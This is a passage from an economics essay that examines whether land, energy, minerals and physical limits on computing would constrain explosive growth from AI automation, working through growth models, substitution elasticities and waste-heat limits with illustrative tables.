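| 5% | 11.1% | 7.8% | 9 billion |
| 10% | 10.4% | 5.5% | 51,000 |
| 30% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 17 |

Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. If the share stayed that low, land would hardly slow this economy's growth for decades.

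If technology keeps improving at rate g, growth never stops and approaches the Solow model's long-run rate, g/(1 − α), which is 20 times g when land's share is 5%. But an economy can take more than a century to get near such a rate, as in the earlier example with α at 0.9.

### The knife-edge objection

The AK result of steady growth from accumulation alone requires α to be exactly 1. If α is slightly below 1, growth eventually fades because of diminishing returns. If it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects to forecasts of explosive growth on these grounds. It treats explosive growth in such models as a trivial consequence of this sensitivity, and points out that economists usually regard the AK model as a toy.

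The mathematics is correct, but it describes the very long run. After 20 years, the economy with no land constraint is growing by 11.7% a year and the one with α at 0.95 by 9.5%. For forecasts of the next few decades, α only has to be close to 1.

The essay makes a stronger case against applying estimates from today's economy to one many times larger. Land's share of income is low now, when people are scarce, but it could be much higher once machines are abundant, and a constant α rules that out by assumption.

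### How research lowers the threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that α can be well below 1 if growth also increases the resources going into research. Suppose machines do the research too, and an economy uses 1% more machines in production and puts 1% more resources into research. The extra machines raise output by α%. The extra research eventually improves technology by r%, which raises output by another r%, for a total increase of (α + r)%.

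If α + r is above 1, output rises by more than the inputs did. Reinvesting the extra output then produces a larger increase in the next round, and growth accelerates. The condition is therefore

α > 1 − r

Erdil and Besiroglu take r = 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues. Growth can then accelerate whenever α exceeds 0.68, so fixed inputs could account for almost a third of income without preventing acceleration.

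This is a threshold for acceleration, though, and growth just above it accelerates extremely slowly. With the simple research rule from the last section, and with capital and research spending in constant proportion to output, the growth rate is proportional to

Y^(1 − (1−α)/r)

With r at 0.32, this gives:

| α | Change in the growth rate each time output doubles | Output by the time growth rises from 5% to 30% (start = 1) |
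|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +79% | 8 |
| 0.9 | +61% | 14 |
| 0.8 | +30% | 120 |
| 0.7 | +4% | 3 trillion |
| 0.6 | −16% | Never |

In practice, capital would lag behind accelerating output, so the figures in the last column would be higher. An α of 0.7 passes Erdil and Besiroglu's test, but the economy would have to grow three-trillion-fold to reach 30% growth, which is impossible on Earth. Explosive growth probably requires an α of at least 0.8 or 0.9 to be achievable.

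### Whether 0.32 is the right number

Bloom and colleagues found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.5% a year, to keep income per person growing at a steady rate. With an r of 0.32, that increase improves technology by a little under 2% a year.

The Foundation for American Innovation expects r to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough, partly because it argues that ideas help the wider economy less than they help the firm or industry that has them. A pizzeria that reinvests in better pizza-making may keep improving, but people eventually want hamburgers instead, and ideas about pizza may not help to make those. However, Bloom and colleagues' figure of 0.32 is for the whole US economy, so it already reflects how poorly ideas spread between industries.

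The essay also cites Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional worker worth little. The Solow model predicts this when a country adds labour faster than everything else. The example is weaker evidence about an economy that also builds equipment for its new workers.

The strongest reason for doubt is that nobody has seen research effort grow as fast as automation might allow. Some research has to happen in sequence, and if thousands of laboratories pursue the same ideas at once, much of their work will overlap. There are also reasons to think that 0.32 is too low. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of 0.6 by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who correct for a decline in the average ability of researchers as the profession expanded. Copies of a single capable AI system would not decline in average ability as their number grew.

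If natural resources kept their present share of under 5%, r would have to fall below 0.05 to prevent acceleration. A smaller fall in r would still slow the acceleration. With α at 0.95, output would have to rise 36-fold for growth to go from 5% to 30% if r were 0.1, compared with eightfold if r were 0.32.

Erdil and Besiroglu say there is little evidence on α in an economy short of something other than labour, so they try a rough historical calculation. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the first farming societies, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. From this they estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true chance is substantially lower, partly because the threshold of 0.68 is so easy to meet. But an α just above 0.68 gives almost no acceleration,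 which weakens that reason.

### Hanson's model of cheap robots

Growth can jump despite fixed inputs. In the model of cheap robots described earlier, it rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives labour an exponent of 0.25, computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. These add up to 0.77, leaving 0.23 for inputs that the economy cannot increase, such as land.

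General technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Before robots are worth buying, long-run growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

The top line adds up the sources of growth. Dividing by 0.48 accounts for the extra capital that people buy as output rises. Once robots are cheaper than people, they provide nearly all the labour, so labour's 0.25 joins the 0.02 for computers and the population no longer matters:

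(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

Nearly all of the jump depends on robots continuing to get cheaper as fast as computers do. If their price stopped falling when they took over, long-run growth would be 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before. If their price halved every ten years, growth would be about 12%. Hanson also assumes that capital never wears out and new machines start work at once.

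Hanson considers a case in which people keep some jobs because customers want a human. If labour in those jobs has an exponent of 0.05 in the production function, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. This is still very fast, which suggests that a small amount of irreplaceable labour matters less in this model than the price of robots.

To show the role of land more clearly, Trammell and Korinek simplify the model to three inputs: equipment, labour and land. Let equipment have an exponent of a, labour an exponent of b, and land the rest. Technology makes capital more effective at rate g. At first, capital serves only as equipment. Its effective quantity grows at g plus the growth rate of output, so output grows at a × (g + growth), which gives

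growth = a/(1 − a) × g

When capital can also serve as robots, a + b replaces a:

growth = (a + b)/(1 − a − b) × g

The denominator is now land's share. If technology improves only the equipment and robots stay the same, the numerator remains a. With equipment's exponent at 0.3, growth as a multiple of g is:

| Land's share | Before robots | With robots, technology improves both | With robots, technology improves equipment only |
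|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.43 | 19 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 9 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 2.3 | 1 |

If technology improves both by 2% a year, growth rises from 0.9% to 18% when land's share is 10%, but only to 4.7% when it is 30%. Land's share therefore has a large effect on the growth rate even when land never stops growth.

In the version where robots improve along with equipment, their effective number rises faster than output, so the wage of a worker who competes with them falls towards zero. Wages stagnate in the version where only equipment improves.

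### When nothing can replace the land

These models all set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and machines at 1, so firms can make up for scarce land indefinitely by using more machines, as when they put up taller buildings. Trammell and Korinek also describe a model by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz in which σ is below 1. Land is plentiful at first, so its owners receive only a small share of income. As machines multiply, demand for land rises but its supply stays fixed, and landowners end up with almost all income.

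The next table compares σ = 1 with σ = 0.5, starting in both cases with a land share of 10%:

| Machines | Output, σ = 1 | Land's share, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Land's share, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 10% | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 63 | 10% | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 9.9 | 99% |

With σ at 0.5, output can never exceed ten times its starting level. The two economies look similar at first, but after a tenfold increase in machines, landowners receive more than half of all income in the σ = 0.5 economy. A rising share of income for the owners of land, energy or minerals would therefore be a warning sign before growth stopped.

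Today's low resource share does not show that resources are easy to replace. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of σ between energy and other inputs are often well below 1 over a few years but rise considerably over longer periods. They interpret this as evidence that the share has stayed low because people kept finding ways to get more from each unit of energy and material. If that continued under full automation, the ceiling on output would keep rising, and output would eventually grow as fast as the productivity of the scarce resource. If that productivity grew 2% a year, output would eventually grow at 2% too, which is an ordinary modern rate.

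There could still be a period of rapid acceleration before then. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, growth starts to slow only when the resource share is high enough to reverse the condition α + r > 1. With r at 0.32, that happens at a share of 32%. From a starting share of 5%, and with no improvement in how productively people use the resource, output would by then have risen by a factor of

(0.32/0.05)^(σ/(1−σ))

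If resources are fixed, adding machines can raise output to at most 2.2 times its starting level when σ, the elasticity of substitution between resources and machines, is 0.3. The limit is 6.4 times when σ is 0.5 and about 1,700 times when σ is 0.8. An economy would have plenty of room for explosive growth at the highest value, but little at the other two unless it quickly learned to use resources more efficiently. The long-run value of σ is therefore one of the most useful numbers for economists to estimate better.

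People also need land to live on. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation raises the price of a good in fixed supply, such as land, if and only if people end up spending less in total on the automated good. Automation therefore doesn't necessarily enrich landowners. Suppose cars become 90% cheaper. If people buy five times as many, their spending on cars halves and they have more left to bid for houses in good locations. If they buy twenty times as many, their spending on cars doubles and they have less left for housing. The paper also finds that a fixed stock of computers earns lasting scarcity profits only if people need all the computing it can do.

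### How much energy and land is left

Physical limits make endless exponential growth impossible on a finite planet, as Trammell and Korinek acknowledge. A growth forecast depends on whether the economy reaches those limits before growth becomes explosive or long afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold before it equalled the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand almost 70-fold. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that energy use could rise further, about 8,600-fold, because they count about four times as much sunlight and about half as much current energy use.

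Collecting all that sunlight would mean covering the whole planet with perfect solar panels, so the practical limit is much lower. Nuclear fusion would not remove the limit, even though the oceans contain an enormous amount of fusion fuel, because all the energy people use eventually turns into heat that the Earth has to radiate into space. Fusion would add to the heat that the Earth already receives from sunlight.

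Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Energy use would have to stop growing long before then. By the same law of radiation, waste heat would warm the surface by about 3°C once energy use reached roughly 250 times its present level, and probably sooner, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

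The next table shows how long the economy would take to reach each limit if its use of energy or land grew at a steady rate:

| Limit | Multiple of present use | Years at 3% | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-up areas cover all habitable land | 67 | 140 | 44 | 16 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 3°C | 250 | 190 | 58 | 21 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 310 | 95 | 35 |
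| Waste heat boils water at the surface | 22,000 | 340 | 105 | 38 |
| Energy use equals the sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,030 | 320 | 117 |

Because growth compounds, a much higher limit takes only a little longer to reach. At 30% growth a year, use would reach 8,600 times its present level 14 years after reaching 250 times.

For the same reason, these limits still leave room for explosive growth. A hundredfold increase in output takes about 17 years at 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that even if resource use had to rise in proportion to output, there would be enough room for explosive growth as long as the transition to full automation took 20 years or less.

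Physical limits are a stronger objection to a gradual growth explosion than to a sudden one, because a slower acceleration could reach those limits before growth becomes very fast. In the earlier example of a Type I growth explosion with technology improving by 2% a year, growth took about 70 years to reach 30%, by which time output was roughly 10,000 times its starting level. If energy use rose in proportion, it would exceed the total supply of sunlight on Earth before then, and growth would never reach 30%. With technology improving by 10% a year, growth reached 30% after about 12 years, when output was only nine times its starting level.

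But energy use need not rise in proportion to output. If a hundredfold rise in output required only a tenfold rise in energy, the slow explosion would need about 100 times current energy use, which is below all the energy limits in the table. Such a ratio seems plausible for an economy that increasingly produces software, medicine and better designs, but less plausible for one that grows by using robots to build more robots.

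Nachtrieb and Smith's timetable is also an extrapolation, not a prediction. They extend the recent growth in data centres' electricity use, about 15% a year, for generations. They acknowledge that rising electricity prices would reduce the profits from AI and slow its expansion. The power shortages of 2026 are a separate problem, caused by the time it takes to build and connect power plants, even though most of the Earth's energy supply remains unused.

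### Minerals

Growth also depends on materials. The usual worry is about rare-earth metals, which manufacturers use in electronics and industrial equipment. Trammell and Korinek argue that these metals should not permanently hold back growth as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them, because they occur in small concentrations throughout the Earth's crust.

As ores become poorer, mining each tonne of metal takes more energy and equipment. If miners have to process ten times as much rock per tonne, machines will cost more, and in an AK economy a higher price for machines lowers growth permanently. Minerals could therefore slow growth well before they run out. The effect depends on how much of a machine's cost is metal and on whether automation lowers mining costs faster than poorer ores raise them.

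### Physical limits on computing

Computing has far more room to expand than energy use as a whole, because chips still use much more energy than physics requires. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how far each source of extra computing power could go:

| Source of computing power | Possible increase |
|---|---|
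| More efficient chips of the current kind | 200-fold |
| Chips close to the theoretical limit on efficiency | About 3 million-fold |
| A larger share of the world's electricity for AI chips | 100-fold |
| All the solar energy available on Earth | A further 3,000-fold |

The theoretical limit on the energy efficiency of computing is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid this limit, but nobody knows whether such a machine would be practical.

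Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so a 100-fold increase would bring them to between 10 and 30%. Together with a 200-fold gain in efficiency, that would allow 20,000 times as much computation with no increase in the total electricity supply. Computation growing at 30% a year would take about 38 years to reach that level. But other users would have to give up some of their electricity, and chip efficiency would have to keep improving, although efficiency gains have slowed for conventional processors.

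Better software could add much more. Forethought's central guess is that it could make AI systems a trillion times as efficient to train, but that guess relies on an uncertain comparison with how much computation a person's brain performs as they grow up.

Physical production has much less room than computing to become more energy-efficient. Chips can do 200 times as much calculation for the same energy, a gain no furnace can match in melting steel. Energy would not prevent decades of explosive growth if output could grow with computation alone, but the limits on energy and land would apply much sooner if growth also required proportionally more steel, transport and construction.
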